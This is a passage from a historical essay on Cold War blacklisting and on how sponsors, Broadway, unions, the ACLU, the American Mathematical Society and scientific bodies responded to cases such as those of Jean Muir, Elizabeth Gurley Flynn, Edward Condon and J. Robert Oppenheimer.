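Blacklisting in radio and television began a little later and came from outside the government. Three former FBI agents founded a weekly newsletter, *Counterattack*, in 1947. In June 1950 they published *Red Channels*, a booklet that listed 151 people in broadcasting and the allegedly Communist causes each had supported. Its disclaimer that these connections might have been innocent made it almost impossible for anyone listed to win a lawsuit.

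Some entries in *Red Channels* were wrong. It listed Ireene Wicker, who performed for children as the Singing Lady, as a supporter of a Communist city councilman. Her lawyer got a court order to examine all 30,000 names on the man's nominating petitions and did not find hers. The Kellogg Company had already canceled her contract, and she never regained her standing. In 1954 a producer, Charles Martin, testified that he had refused to hire another actor on the list even though he didn't think the man sympathized with communism. "We quarantine everybody in the book," he told the court. "We cannot take any chances."

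Martin had sponsors to think about. At the time a single advertiser often paid for a whole program, and its advertising agency helped choose the cast. Cogley points out that a film studio might take on a controversial subject if it expected to gain more viewers than it lost. But a company selling toothpaste or gelatin wanted everyone to like its show. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, argued that his company belonged to 85,000 shareholders and bought airtime only to sell its products, so hiring an artist who was likely to offend the public would waste their money. This argument is reasonable if the public would be offended, but sponsors rarely checked whether it would.

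### Jean Muir and Gypsy Rose Lee

In August 1950 General Foods' advertising agency announced that Jean Muir, a former film actress, would play the mother in *The Aldrich Family*, an NBC television comedy that advertised Jell-O. *Red Channels* listed her. According to Bunk, she had briefly belonged to the Congress of American Women, a feminist organization with suspected Communist links.

Theodore Kirkpatrick, one of Counterattack's editors, phoned several people and asked them to protest. A rabbi named Benjamin Schultz called to object to Muir and claimed to speak for two million Americans, which nobody checked. According to Time, the whole campaign consisted of a handful of telegrams and 20 telephone calls. NBC postponed the premiere, and General Foods dropped Muir and paid her contract in full. The company never had to claim she was a Communist, because its stated objection was that she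 was controversial, and the protest had made her so. Muir said she considered communism vicious. The New York Times critic Jack Gould wrote that General Foods had "put a policing power behind the allegations" (quoted in Heinl Radio-Television News Service, *Miss Muir Seen Convicted Without Day in Court*, 1950).

At about the same time, Ed Clamage, an American Legion official in Chicago, wired ABC's president, Robert Kintner, to ask what he meant to do about *What Makes You Tick?*, a new radio show starring the burlesque performer Gypsy Rose Lee. *Red Channels* had tied her to four suspect groups. According to Time's *Radio*, Kintner asked for proof that Lee was a Communist, and Clamage could offer only *Red Channels*. Kintner would not accept the booklet as proof, and the case ended there. Lee denied everything and listed about 300 benefit appearances that *Red Channels* had left out. She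 stayed on the air, and ABC received an honorable mention in the 1950 Peabody Awards, described in the awards' *ABC, Its President, Robert E. Kintner, and his associates*.

Both women were about to start a new show, were listed in the same booklet, and denied the charge. Kintner asked whether the charge was true and expected the accuser to prove it, while General Foods asked whether it would bother customers, as almost any charge would. General Foods was not breaking a commitment to Muir, because it was following its "long standing policy" about controversial people.

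The comparison is imperfect because the protest against Lee seems to have been smaller and Kintner may have had less to lose. Lee (1950) joked in a Variety column that the show was "not sponsored by" a watch company. If it had no sponsor at all, no advertiser could threaten to leave. So the case shows that a network president could demand proof and come out of it well, but not that a food company could have done the same with as little harm to itself.

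General Foods' own research suggests that it could have. The company hired George Gallup's polling organization to measure the damage, and Cogley quotes the results from Miller's *The Judges and the Judged* (1952), a study sponsored by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Fewer than 40 percent of the people polled had heard of the Muir affair. Of those, fewer than 3 percent connected her with General Foods or Jell-O, or about one in a hundred of everyone polled. When the company asked its sales offices whether the publicity had hurt sales, the usual answer was "Muir? Who's Muir?" The company had already fired her when the poll was taken, so the results don't show how long a campaign might have lasted if it had kept her.

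In September 1950 General Foods announced that it would "temporarily" suspend its policy against using controversial performers. It had already heard of four letters protesting about Philip Loeb, who played Jake in *The Goldbergs*. Loeb finished the season, but General Foods then dropped the show, and NBC picked it up without him. The suspension had lasted less than a year, and it was the closest any major sponsor came to a commitment.

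### Paying to know whom not to hire

General Foods had drawn boycott threats from both sides by firing Muir. The industry concluded that it was better not to hire controversial people, since liberals would then have no firing to protest. By 1952 agencies and networks were quietly checking names before casting. Cogley found that most of the people doing this privately opposed it.

CBS went further than its rivals and made every employee sign a loyalty oath. Employees had to certify that they had never belonged to an organization on the attorney general's list, or explain why their membership had not been meaningful. The oath was not very reliable. Allan Sloane, a writer, signed it and later testified that he had hidden a short spell in the Communist Party. From about 1951 CBS executives also vetted the writers and performers whom producers wanted to use. When they rejected someone, the producer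 heard only "Sorry, we can't clear" over the phone. CBS exempted its news division from the strictest rules, so Edward R. Murrow could broadcast his criticism of McCarthy while entertainers at the same network could not get work.

Other companies used consultants. Vincent Hartnett, who had worked on *Red Channels*, called himself a "talent consultant" and charged agencies and sponsors $5 for a first report on a performer and $2 for each further check. He also wrote to actors directly. In a letter to Leslie Barrett, he wrongly identified Barrett as a man photographed marching in a Communist May Day parade and said he would draw his own conclusions if Barrett did not reply.

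Much of the pressure came from Laurence Johnson, who owned four supermarkets in Syracuse, New York. He threatened to hang signs over the products of companies whose programs used "subversives". Advertising executives cited Johnson as proof that blacklisting was good business, but the few times anyone challenged him, he seems to have lost. The six Syracuse radio and television stations agreed to ignore his complaints unless he could document them, and the local protests about records stopped. In Los Angeles, a coffee company stood by the newscaster Chet Huntley when his critics threatened a boycott, and its sales rose because his supporters bought more coffee.

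To be cleared for work in broadcasting, performers had to satisfy their accusers, which took more than innocence. *Red Channels* claimed that one actor had fought in Spain for the Communist-organized Abraham Lincoln Brigade. He could prove that he had not, but it took him four years to get back to regular work. AWARE, Inc., an anti-Communist pressure group in the industry, published a twelve-step guide that told people in his position to go to the FBI, name the people who had drawn them into bad company and support anti-Communist groups. Anyone who opposed blacklisting would have had trouble meeting these conditions.

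Hartnett defended the blacklist by saying that Communists had started the practice, hiring their friends and refusing to hire their enemies. Cogley found some truth in this, since a few programs kept hiring people on the left and almost never used active anti-Communists. But that favoritism was informal and patchy, and Vinton Hayworth, one of the industry's best-known anti-Communists, was among the most frequently employed television actors in 1949–50.

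### Broadway

Broadway had no lists, security officers or clearance system, according to Cogley. HUAC came to New York in August 1955 to investigate the theater. *Broadway and the Blacklist*, an account from the New York musicians' union, Local 802 AFM, attributes the visit to anger that people driven out of Hollywood were working openly on the stage. The committee called 23 witnesses, and 22 refused to cooperate. They went back to their jobs on Broadway, whereas in film or television they could have expected no work until they were cleared. One actor who had taken the Fifth got a new, longer contract with better pay.

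On September 28, 1951, the council of the stage actors' union, Actors' Equity, resolved that blacklisting was "hostile to the fundamental purposes of this Association" and promised to defend members, according to the union. The next year the union and the League of New York Theatres, which represented producers, added a paragraph condemning blacklisting to their standard agreement. This agreement does not explain why Broadway had no blacklist, because Broadway had already gone more than a year after *Red Channels* without one. Cogley thought that the agreement had "little practical value" and mattered more as an expression of an attitude. He did write, however, that joint action by the union and the League probably saved a play from closing in Wilmington, Delaware, in 1951.

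Money explains more of the difference. A play was cheap compared with a film or a television series, and its producer raised the money from individual backers, who mostly cared whether it would sell. Plays had no sponsors with brands to protect. In 1955 Arthur Miller could not work in film or television, but his only difficulty on Broadway was choosing among willing investors. New York theatergoers were unlikely to stay away because of an actor's politics. Tourists might have objected at home, but they were on holiday and nobody was organizing them.

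Cogley also gave a lot of weight to the theater's tradition of judging people by their talent. Touring productions offer a rough test of this explanation, because they took the same tradition to different audiences and had much more trouble. The star's illness and Legion pressure over a cast member led to the cancellation of *Saint Joan* in Chicago. In Syracuse, the producer Michael Ellis withdrew the actor Albert Dekker after a protest. When protesters turned on another of his performers, ticket sales fell sharply and he gave up the venture. So boycotts could work, and tradition was not enough to save a small producer. But the Metropolitan Opera, far richer and more famous, refused the same Legion post's demand that it fire the comedian Jack Gilford.

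Broadway failed some people too. Producers avoided a few performers known mainly for their politics, such as the singer Paul Robeson. The songwriter Yip Harburg said that Broadway had no real blacklist, but that he could not stage his musical *Finian's Rainbow* again because of its content.

The theater could not protect its people from blacklisting in other industries. The case of Loeb, an Equity member, shows the difference most clearly because he faced the same accusation in both television and theater. He could not get work in television, but he acted in *Time Out for Ginger* on Broadway and on tour, and the play ran ten months in Chicago even though Clamage tried to organize a boycott there. The work did not restore his career or his confidence, and he killed himself in September 1955. Margaret Webster, a fellow Equity member, wrote that he "died of a sickness commonly called 'the blacklist.'"

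### John Henry Faulk's lawsuit

Blacklisted performers had little chance of suing the companies that turned them away, because those companies were careful never to give politics as the reason. John Henry Faulk, who had his own radio show, instead sued his accusers, AWARE, Hartnett and Johnson, for libel. A New York Supreme Court ruling in *Faulk v. Aware, Inc* (1956) shows that the case was under way by August of that year.

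The case did not reach a jury until June 28, 1962, according to The Texas Observer (1962). The jury awarded Faulk $1 million in compensatory damages from the three defendants, plus punitive damages of $1.25 million each from AWARE and Hartnett, according to Leagle. Johnson had died before the verdict, so the jury could not award punitive damages against him. The total of $3.5 million was the largest libel award up to that time. On appeal, judges cut the punitive damages to $100,000 for Hartnett and $50,000 for AWARE, according to Lexplug's *John Henry Faulk v. Aware, Inc., Hartnett, and Johnson*. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the reduced award in July 1964 in *Faulk v. Aware, Inc* (1964).

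The encyclopedia article *John Henry Faulk v. Aware, Inc., et al* credits the verdict with ending private blacklisting. The verdict must have made accusing people riskier, but no network, agency or sponsor was a defendant, so the companies that had acted on the accusations paid no damages. Some performers also stayed off network television long after the verdict. The folk singer Pete Seeger, listed in *Red Channels* in 1950, did not return until the fall of 1967, according to Doherty, in *Hollywood Blacklist*.

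## Did unions, professional societies and civil liberties groups protect their members?

Some unions, professional societies and civil liberties groups helped accused people, while others expelled Communists instead. Because these organizations existed to protect or represent people, they should have been the institutions most likely to stand by the accused. Actors' Equity promised to defend blacklisted members, and the AAUP campaigned for Lee Lorch at Fisk. Passing a resolution against loyalty tests carried little risk, but helping a particular person could lose an organization money, members or official goodwill.

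### What it cost a union to refuse

Union officers had to renew the Taft-Hartley Act's non-Communist affidavit every year, and a local union complied only if the officers of its national union signed too. In *Non-Communist Affidavits*, Greenwald (1952) reviewed the labor board's rulings to determine what a union lost if its officers refused to sign. The board left the union off the ballot in workplace elections and threw out write-in votes for it. If an employer refused to bargain, the board would not hear the union's complaint.

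The union kept more than Congress probably intended, though. It could still strike, federal courts would still enforce its contracts, and a contract could block a rival's request for an election for up to two years. Individual members could still complain to the board if their employer fired or threatened them for union activity. In 1950 the board received 8,353 allegations that employers had interfered with employees' individual rights, compared with 1,309 that they had refused to bargain.

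A strong union could get by without the board, but a weak one had a much harder time. In Washington, D.C., the company that ran the cafeterias in federal buildings refused to negotiate with Local 471, a mostly African American union, unless its officers and those of its parent union signed. In the winter of 1948, 1,400 members went on strike for 78 days (Simpson 2018, *Against the cold wind*). Large unions were vulnerable too. The United Electrical Workers (UE), the third-largest union in its federation, also refused to sign. According to UE's *1948*, rival unions then asked the board for elections in workplaces that UE already represented, knowing that UE's name could not appear on the ballot.

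### The refusal that collapsed

The unions came fairly close to a joint refusal, which the leading universities never tried. About four in five American unions had not complied when the two national federations, the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), held their conventions in October 1947. John L. Lewis, the leader of the mine workers, urged the AFL not to sign. He argued that if unions did nothing, they would bring no cases to the board, and everyone would see that the law served only employers.

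George Meany, the AFL's secretary-treasurer, replied that the federation had 1,390 small local unions directly under it, which could not use the board unless the AFL's own officers signed. These locals had about a quarter of a million members and supplied roughly half of the AFL's revenue. The delegates voted overwhelmingly to comply, with only the mine workers and the printers opposed. Lewis was an AFL vice president, and his refusal could have kept the federation out of compliance, so the convention decided that vice presidents no longer counted as officers. Lewis soon left the AFL and never signed.

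Lewis's plan depended on almost every union refusing to sign, and any union could gain an advantage by signing. Simpson writes that most AFL leaders signed quickly because they wanted a weapon against opponents inside their own unions and against CIO rivals that had not signed. Meany's argument was also reasonable. The directly chartered locals would have suffered if the AFL had refused, and many of them were probably too small to win recognition by striking.

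The CIO's convention declared that it "cannot and will not acquiesce" in the law, but the CIO let each of its unions decide whether to sign. Its president, Philip Murray, who also led the steelworkers, said he would not. The auto workers' union soon told its officers to sign. Its president, Walter Reuther, then used the requirement to drive Communists out of the leadership of some of its largest locals.

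Murray's own union held out for almost two years. The Trotskyist writer Dobbs (1948) reported that Murray said the steel companies would not renegotiate wages the following year unless he signed. The steelworkers challenged the requirement in court, but in July 1949, before the Supreme Court had ruled, their executive board directed the officers to sign so that the union could protect its members and recruit new ones.

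McKinney (1948) listed the miners, steelworkers, printers and electrical workers among the unions that had not signed by March of that year. He warned readers of *Labor Action*, a socialist newspaper, that it was naive to treat them all as progressive and militant. He was right that refusal did not follow politics closely. Lewis, the miners' leader, was not left-wing, but the electrical workers' leaders were. The miners could probably refuse more safely than most because coal companies had to deal with them whether or not the board was involved.

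### The CIO expels eleven unions

Murray was never a Communist, but for years he had put the CIO's unity ahead of fighting Communists. By the spring of 1947 he was telling its executive council that a union officer who served "outside interests" was a traitor. According to *Philip Murray, 'Rights and Duties,' and the CIO*, the decisive break came when Communists in the CIO backed a third party in the 1948 presidential election, on instructions from Communist Party leaders who were following Soviet foreign policy. Murray thought this amounted to helping the Republicans win. Time reported that the CIO fired Harry Bridges, the leader of the West Coast dockworkers, as a regional director because he would not oppose Henry Wallace, the third party's candidate.

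In May 1949 Murray told twelve left-wing unions to follow the CIO's anti-Communist policy or face expulsion, according to Case Western Reserve University's *CIO (PURGE) CONVENTION*. That fall the convention delegates gave Murray and his executive board what Time's *national affairs on the run* called "virtually absolute power" over the CIO's member unions. By the end of 1950 the CIO had expelled eleven unions. They had about 780,000 members by Time's figures, roughly a fifth of the CIO's 3.6 million in the late 1940s.

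Signing the affidavit did not save these unions. Greenwald points out that most had signed before the CIO expelled them, and that it expelled none for refusing to sign. He quotes another writer's view that the CIO would have acted much the same without the law, because its members disagreed so sharply about Wallace, American aid to Europe and later the Korean War.

Murray's concern about party discipline had a basis in fact. Communists had been skilled organizers for the CIO from the start and often became leaders, as *CIO Anticommunist Drive* describes. Some of them changed their positions when Moscow did. During the Second World War, Bridges supported a no-strike pledge and a plan for cooperating with employers. Most other unions made similar concessions, but his members noticed that his position matched Moscow's. Lindsey, in *1948 West Coast Maritime Strike*, quotes a heckler who told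 Bridges not to expect the men to give up their conditions "just because your pal Joe Stalin is in trouble".

But the CIO expelled whole unions instead of removing individual officers for disloyalty to their members. Most members of those unions were not Communists and had chosen their own leaders. Koch argues in *Anti-Communism in the American Labor Movements* that the CIO had begun as a relatively democratic organization controlled by its members but was no longer one by 1950.

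The expulsions did not satisfy the government either. In 1951 the attorney general asked Congress to make the affidavit cover the previous twelve months, because officers could resign from the Communist Party shortly before signing. In March 1952, more than a year after the last expulsions, a Senate subcommittee was still holding hearings on Communist domination of unions. The CIO might have been treated worse if it had kept the eleven unions, but it gave up a great many members for very uncertain protection.

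### How the dockworkers survived

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which Bridges led, had won its main fight before the CIO expelled it in 1950. In 1948 the West Coast employers tried and failed to take back control of the hiring hall, the office that sent men out to jobs. Before the union ran the hall, gang bosses took bribes, and employers could blacklist known union supporters. Union control made it hard for an employer to quietly stop hiring a man because of his politics, which the television networks were soon doing to actors.

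The government obtained an 80-day order against a strike, and the labor board held a vote on the employers' last offer. The union asked its members to boycott the vote. According to ILWU's *Looking back at the 1948 strike*, 26,965 workers were eligible and none voted. The strike began on September 2. The employers then refused to negotiate with officers who had not signed the affidavit. Bridges replied that refusing to sign broke no law, and that the employers were trying to choose the union's negotiators. He also offered to have a committee of ordinary strikers, with no officers, negotiate instead, but the employers rejected that too.

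After Truman won the presidential election in November, the employers replaced their own negotiators. The strike ended after 95 days. The union kept the hiring hall and its right to elect the dispatcher who ran it.

Lindsey attributes the victory to the ILWU's internal democracy. The members were generally more conservative than Bridges and the union's other leaders, and some wanted the Communists out. They were also divided by race, and the locals in Portland and San Pedro were segregated. But they had a say in running the union, and the older men remembered what hiring had been like before 1934. The employers tried to use the Communist issue to split the members from their leaders. Because the employers were also trying to take away the hiring hall, even members who disliked Bridges had a good reason to strike.

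The National Union of Marine Cooks and Stewards joined the same strike, and the CIO expelled it at the same time as the ILWU. It had a hiring hall too, but only about 5,000 members, and Jamin, in *Marine Cooks and Stewards Union*, dates its demise to 1954. Its small size was probably a disadvantage. The Coast Guard's loyalty program could also keep its members from sailing, whatever the union did.

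### The ACLU and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) defended Communists' rights but did not want Communists running it. In April 1939 it published a statement by its founder, Roger Baldwin, on why it defended free speech for Nazis, fascists and Communists. In February 1940 its board adopted a resolution, also by Baldwin, against having members of any organization that supported totalitarian dictatorship on its governing committees or staff. Communists could still join, and the ACLU promised to keep defending them. It maintained that it had not broken any commitment.

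The ACLU's board removed Elizabeth Gurley Flynn under the rule. Flynn, a famous labor organizer and charter member of the ACLU, had joined the Communist Party in 1937. She refused to resign, and the board heard her case for six hours on May 7, 1940. *Of Pragmatism and Principle* (Neuborne, 2006) reconstructs the vote as a nine-to-nine tie, with two abstentions, which the chairman broke against her. Flynn was waiting outside and nobody asked her to vote, although the board member who had brought the charge did. Her own vote would have defeated that charge. The board also voted 12 to 8 to remove her for two newspaper articles in which she had criticized it.

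According to Today in Civil Liberties History, several other board members secretly belonged to the party. The rule therefore removed someone who was open about her membership but missed the secret members, who were presumably more dangerous if the worry was covert control.

The rule's supporters had serious reasons. Norman Thomas, the Socialist leader, complained that a Communist bloc on the board applied a double standard when Communists were the ones violating civil liberties. The American Communist Party had defended Stalin's August 1939 pact with Hitler and the Soviet invasion of Finland. Martin Dies, the chairman of HUAC, had called for the prosecution of the ACLU.

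Neuborne, a former legal director of the ACLU, had long thought of the expulsion as the ACLU's original sin. After reviewing the history, he concluded that the case for excluding Communist leaders was much stronger than people assumed. He compares the ACLU with the American Committee for Protection of Foreign Born, an immigrants' rights group that Baldwin also founded. In 1940 both groups were successful, and President Roosevelt sent greetings to both. The committee let Communists into key positions, and by 1944 it was attacking the ACLU for challenging the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, because the Communist Party opposed helping anyone it considered pro-Japanese.

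Neuborne's other main example is *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court upheld the deportation of immigrants for past party membership. The committee's lawyers built the challenge around Peter Harisiades, who had remained loyal to the party after it formally dropped him, rather than around people who had left voluntarily years before. This may have been poor judgment, but the Court also ruled against two people who had left, Luigi Mascitti and Dora Coleman, so a more sympathetic client would not obviously have changed the result. The internment episode is better evidence for Neuborne, because there the party's line plainly overrode the group's purpose.

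It is doubtful that the exclusion made the ACLU safer. In October 1939, four months before the board adopted the rule, two of the ACLU's lawyers met Dies and persuaded him that it was not a Communist front, and he said so publicly. The National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing lawyers' association, fared worse. Congress's report *The National Lawyers Guild* attacked it for supporting Communists in court and cited its amicus briefs (written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case) as evidence, including one for Bridges. Still, the ACLU may have avoided similar treatment partly because of its rule.

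The rule also made the ACLU's other work harder. When it protested the persecution of Communists, opponents asked why people too dangerous for the ACLU were not too dangerous for everyone else. In August 1951 it objected when the radio performers' union voted to bar anyone who had been a Communist since 1945. Its letter said that "ordinary labor unions" should not exclude people for their political opinions alone, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. The same year, the ACLU wrote the ban on Communist officers into its constitution. The distinction was hard to explain in 1951, though an advocacy group does have a better claim than a union to choose leaders who share its principles, since a performer might need the union to work.

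Neuborne would have kept the rule as a strong presumption, with exceptions for people like Flynn whose record showed that they believed in free speech. In 1940, Alexander Meiklejohn, a leading free-speech theorist, had wanted the ACLU to judge each person's loyalty to civil liberties and ignore membership. Under either approach, the ACLU would probably have kept Flynn. It repealed the policy and apologized to her in 1976, twelve years after her death.

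### The mathematicians

The American Mathematical Society never excluded Communists, but it struggled to decide whether their dismissals were its concern. *Mathematicians Confront Political Tests* (Lewis and Parshall) traces this hesitation to December 1950, when the society's council announced that the society would hold no meetings at the University of California until the regents dropped their loyalty oath. The next day, members at the business meeting rejected the boycott.

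In 1951 Oklahoma introduced a similar oath, and two of the state's colleges fired seven mathematicians who would not sign. The AMS helped investigate and sent the state's leaders resolutions that criticized the oath but censured nobody. It could do little for Ainsley Diamond, the chairman of one of the departments. A colleague told the investigators privately that the real objection to Diamond was that he was gay. The investigators praised his work, "but he stayed fired", one of them recalled. Diamond and a colleague took their Navy research grant to the University of Kansas.

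In December 1953 the AMS adopted a bylaw that gave its council clearer authority to speak on matters affecting mathematicians. Four cases soon followed. Louis Weisner of Hunter College in New York had volunteered to testify for two accused colleagues. He admitted past party membership, refused to name others, and retired before the city could fire him. Gerald Harrison lost his job at Wayne University in Detroit, and Chandler Davis lost his at the University of Michigan, after both refused to answer HUAC's questions. The fourth case was that of Lorch, whom Fisk declined to keep.

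In January 1955 the AMS authorized its president, Raymond Wilder, to form a committee to help the four men keep working as mathematicians. Wilder, a colleague of Davis's at Michigan, had called for an investigation of how the university had treated the accused professors. But he had trouble finding people to serve, and the committee did very little. Its chairman, Edwin Moise, thought the crisis had passed because most of the men had found other jobs. In March 1956, after an appeal from Lorch, Moise admitted to "sheer negligence".

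By then Lorch and Davis needed money for lawyers, since both had faced charges of contempt of Congress. David Blackwell, a council member, proposed that the council set up a committee to raise money for Lorch. The council turned him down and agreed only to announce a private committee in the society's journal, the *Notices*. Blackwell organized one, and Wilder gave it money but would not join because he thought people would take his name as a sign of the society's support.

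Some senior members had argued that the AMS should stick to mathematics and leave employment disputes to the AAUP. This would have been sensible if the AAUP had been doing its part. There is no sign that Congress or anyone else had threatened the AMS. The main risk its leaders faced was another quarrel among their own members, like the one over California.

Individual mathematicians did more. Lorch helped Weisner get a professorship in Canada that Lorch had turned down. A court acquitted Lorch in November 1957, and the next month the Emergency Civil Liberties Committee, a separate group from the ACLU, made his wife, Grace, guest of honor at its Bill of Rights dinner. Another mathematician, William Pierce, copied Blackwell's idea and raised money for Davis, who lost his appeals and spent six months in federal prison in 1960. The AMS did help Davis by employing him for a time as an editor of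 its journal *Mathematical Reviews*, before the University of Toronto hired him as a professor in 1962.

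## What happened to scientists and institutes that depended on the government?

Most of the accused in the earlier cases lost their jobs because an employer chose to punish them. Scientists who did secret work also needed the government's permission to do it. The government was the only customer for nuclear weapons research, but it needed the scientists too, because few other people understood the subject. This is the closest historical parallel to an AI lab that sells to the military, and it is a test of whether scarce expertise protected the people who had it.

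### Clearance as a punishment

When an agency withdrew someone's security clearance, his employer could no longer give him the secret work it had hired him for. The agency did not have to prosecute him or ask the employer to fire him. It could also reopen a case at any time, so passing one review gave no lasting protection.

The physicist Edward Condon faced both difficulties. He directed the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, when HUAC called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security" in March 1948. In *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, the historian Jessica Wang (2001) traces the attack to his politics. He had campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy and for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, and the committee's chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, strongly opposed both. HUAC quoted a letter in which J. Edgar Hoover wrote that Condon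 had been in contact with an alleged spy, but it left out Hoover's next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts were related to spying.

The Commerce Department, which ran the bureau, stood by Condon and announced that its loyalty board had already cleared him. When the House demanded his file, Truman refused to hand it over, even though the chairman of the Republican National Committee raised the possibility of impeachment. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research, gave Condon a clearance that summer and said it had no doubts about his loyalty.

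The American Physical Society also backed Condon within four days, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Academy of Sciences followed that spring. *AAI Protesting the Politicization of Science* (Peery and Emrich, 2013) describes a protest by five societies of experimental biologists. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in Condon's honor.

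Condon's victory didn't last, and he faced another loyalty review in 1951. That August he left for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works, a private manufacturer. In June 1954 he was cleared to work on a Navy contract there. In October, after the *Washington Post* reported this, the secretary of the Navy revoked the clearance, and Vice President Richard Nixon took credit while campaigning in Montana. Four boards had cleared Condon by then. He first said he would welcome a fifth review, but he gave up in December and left Corning for academia. There is no sign that Corning wanted him to go, but he could not work on military contracts without clearance, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *September 1952*.

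Universities did not need Condon to have clearance, but some also turned him away. New York University offered him the chairmanship of its physics department in January 1955, then withdrew the offer amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal money. At the University of Pennsylvania, Thomas Gates, a trustee who also held high office in the Navy Department, kept him from getting a permanent post. In 1956 he became chairman of physics at Washington University in St. Louis, whose chancellor, the physicist Arthur Compton, had hired other people with political trouble. Condon was never out of work for long, but he had to give up working in both government and industry.

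### The case against Oppenheimer

During the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the atomic bomb. He then chaired the AEC's committee of scientific advisers until 1952. By 1953 he was only a consultant to the AEC, on a contract that ran until June 30, 1954. Lewis Strauss became the AEC's chairman in July 1953 and took steps toward a new investigation of Oppenheimer four days later, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954).

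The AEC's general manager sent Oppenheimer the charges on December 23, in the letter *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953). Nichols suspended his clearance at once, citing Eisenhower's new executive order, and gave him 30 days to request a hearing. The allegations would count against Oppenheimer until he disproved them. Most were about Communist friends, relatives and causes from before 1943. One new allegation was that he had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after the president decided to build it, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

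The AEC could have let Oppenheimer's contract run out. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the official argument against this, that Los Alamos still sent him its most secret reports and other scientists needed to know whether they could consult him. Oppenheimer could also have resigned. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Verna Hobson's Interview*, Oppenheimer's secretary recalled that Albert Einstein advised him to do so. He chose a hearing, partly because he feared that news of the charges would leak and make a quiet resignation look like guilt.

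A three-man board under Gordon Gray, the president of the University of North Carolina, heard Oppenheimer's case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Physics Today counted 38 witnesses besides Oppenheimer and his wife. Thirty did not consider him a security risk, five did, and nobody asked the other three. Only one questioned his loyalty. The AEC later called the hearing just because Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022), by a Los Alamos archivist, calls it plainly unfair. The board had a 3,000-page FBI file, and Oppenheimer's lawyers were not told beforehand who would testify against him.

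On May 27 the board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Gray and the businessman Thomas Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but they thought he had disregarded security rules, was open to influence, and had not been candid with them. They also faulted him for not showing "enthusiastic support" for the hydrogen bomb after the president's decision to develop it, though they rejected claims that he had refused to cooperate or had told others not to work on it. The chemist Ward Evans dissented, writing that nothing in the testimony showed that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb.

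Gray and Morgan also wrote that they might have recommended something else if the regulations had let them use their own judgment. Leslie Groves, the general who had chosen Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, testified that he would not clear him under the 1954 rules but might under different ones.

### How much did his advice count?

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one on June 29 to deny Oppenheimer access to secret data, one day before his clearance would have expired. In the majority opinion, Strauss and two other commissioners based the decision on his "character" and "associations". They wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion in the 1949 debate and that they had attached no importance to it.

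The best evidence against Oppenheimer came from 1943. His friend Haakon Chevalier had passed on a Soviet request for information, which Oppenheimer refused. Oppenheimer waited months to report it, told a security officer a false story, and named Chevalier only when his superior ordered him to. He admitted under oath in 1954 that the story had been "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies". He had also visited Chevalier in Paris in December 1953, just before Nichols sent the charges. Any system for protecting secrets would have to take this conduct seriously.

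The physicist Henry Smyth cast the only vote in Oppenheimer's favor. In his dissent in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), he called the Chevalier episode inexcusable but pointed out that it was eleven years old and that nothing like it had happened since. He defined a security risk as someone who might reveal secrets. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of those eleven years, tapping his phone and opening his mail, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed any.

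The AEC had already considered most of this material when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, although the majority said that the hearing had brought out significant new facts. By 1953 he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, the rules had become stricter, and Strauss, who had wanted the bomb, was chairman. Oppenheimer's advice was probably a large part of why the AEC reopened the case, even if it was not the official reason for the result. The Gray board accepted that he was loyal but counted his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb as a security risk, so his loyalty did not protect him.

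### Protest without a president behind it

The American Physical Society drafted two statements before the outcome of Oppenheimer's security-clearance review was known, one for each result, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026). On June 12, before the AEC voted, the society issued a text based largely on the draft for an unfavorable result. Its council took no position on whether Oppenheimer met the AEC's requirements. The council objected to charges based on policy disagreement, which it called customary in Russia, and argued that advisers who feared such charges would give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The American Institute of Physics, a federation of five societies, debated whether to respond at all.

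At Los Alamos, where the staff needed clearances themselves, a junior physicist named Fred Ribe wrote a petition to Eisenhower and the AEC. He collected 282 signatures within a day and 494 in all. The signers warned that the decision would make it harder to recruit talented scientists for defense laboratories. Strauss replied in writing that the AEC did not want "yes men," and then visited the laboratory, where scientists told him that morale was very poor. He clearly thought their goodwill was worth some effort, but he did not change his vote. Ribe kept his job and eventually led a division at the laboratory.

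The societies had objected at least as quickly in Condon's case, and probably no more forcefully. Condon won in 1948 because the president and the Commerce Department were already on his side. In 1954 the scientists were petitioning the AEC, the agency that had brought the charges. They could have put more pressure on it by refusing to do the work. Their warning about future recruitment was much easier to ignore.

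### Why the Institute for Advanced Study kept its director

The decision ended Oppenheimer's work for the government, but he was also director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, New Jersey. Strauss, the chairman of the agency that had ruled against him, was one of the institute's trustees and so had a say in whether he kept that job.

In July 1954 the chairman of the trustees, Herbert Maass, planned to call a meeting on whether to keep Oppenheimer as director. *Beatrice Stern research files*, a collection of notes from the Institute's archives, records that Oswald Veblen, a mathematician and honorary trustee who had no vote, was furious and wrote to Maass in protest, which changed Maass's mind. Wilmarth Lewis thought that dismissing Oppenheimer would destroy the Institute and was prepared to oppose Maass if the matter came up. Veblen also suggested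 replacing Strauss on the board with "Harry Smythe", presumably Henry Smyth, the dissenting commissioner.

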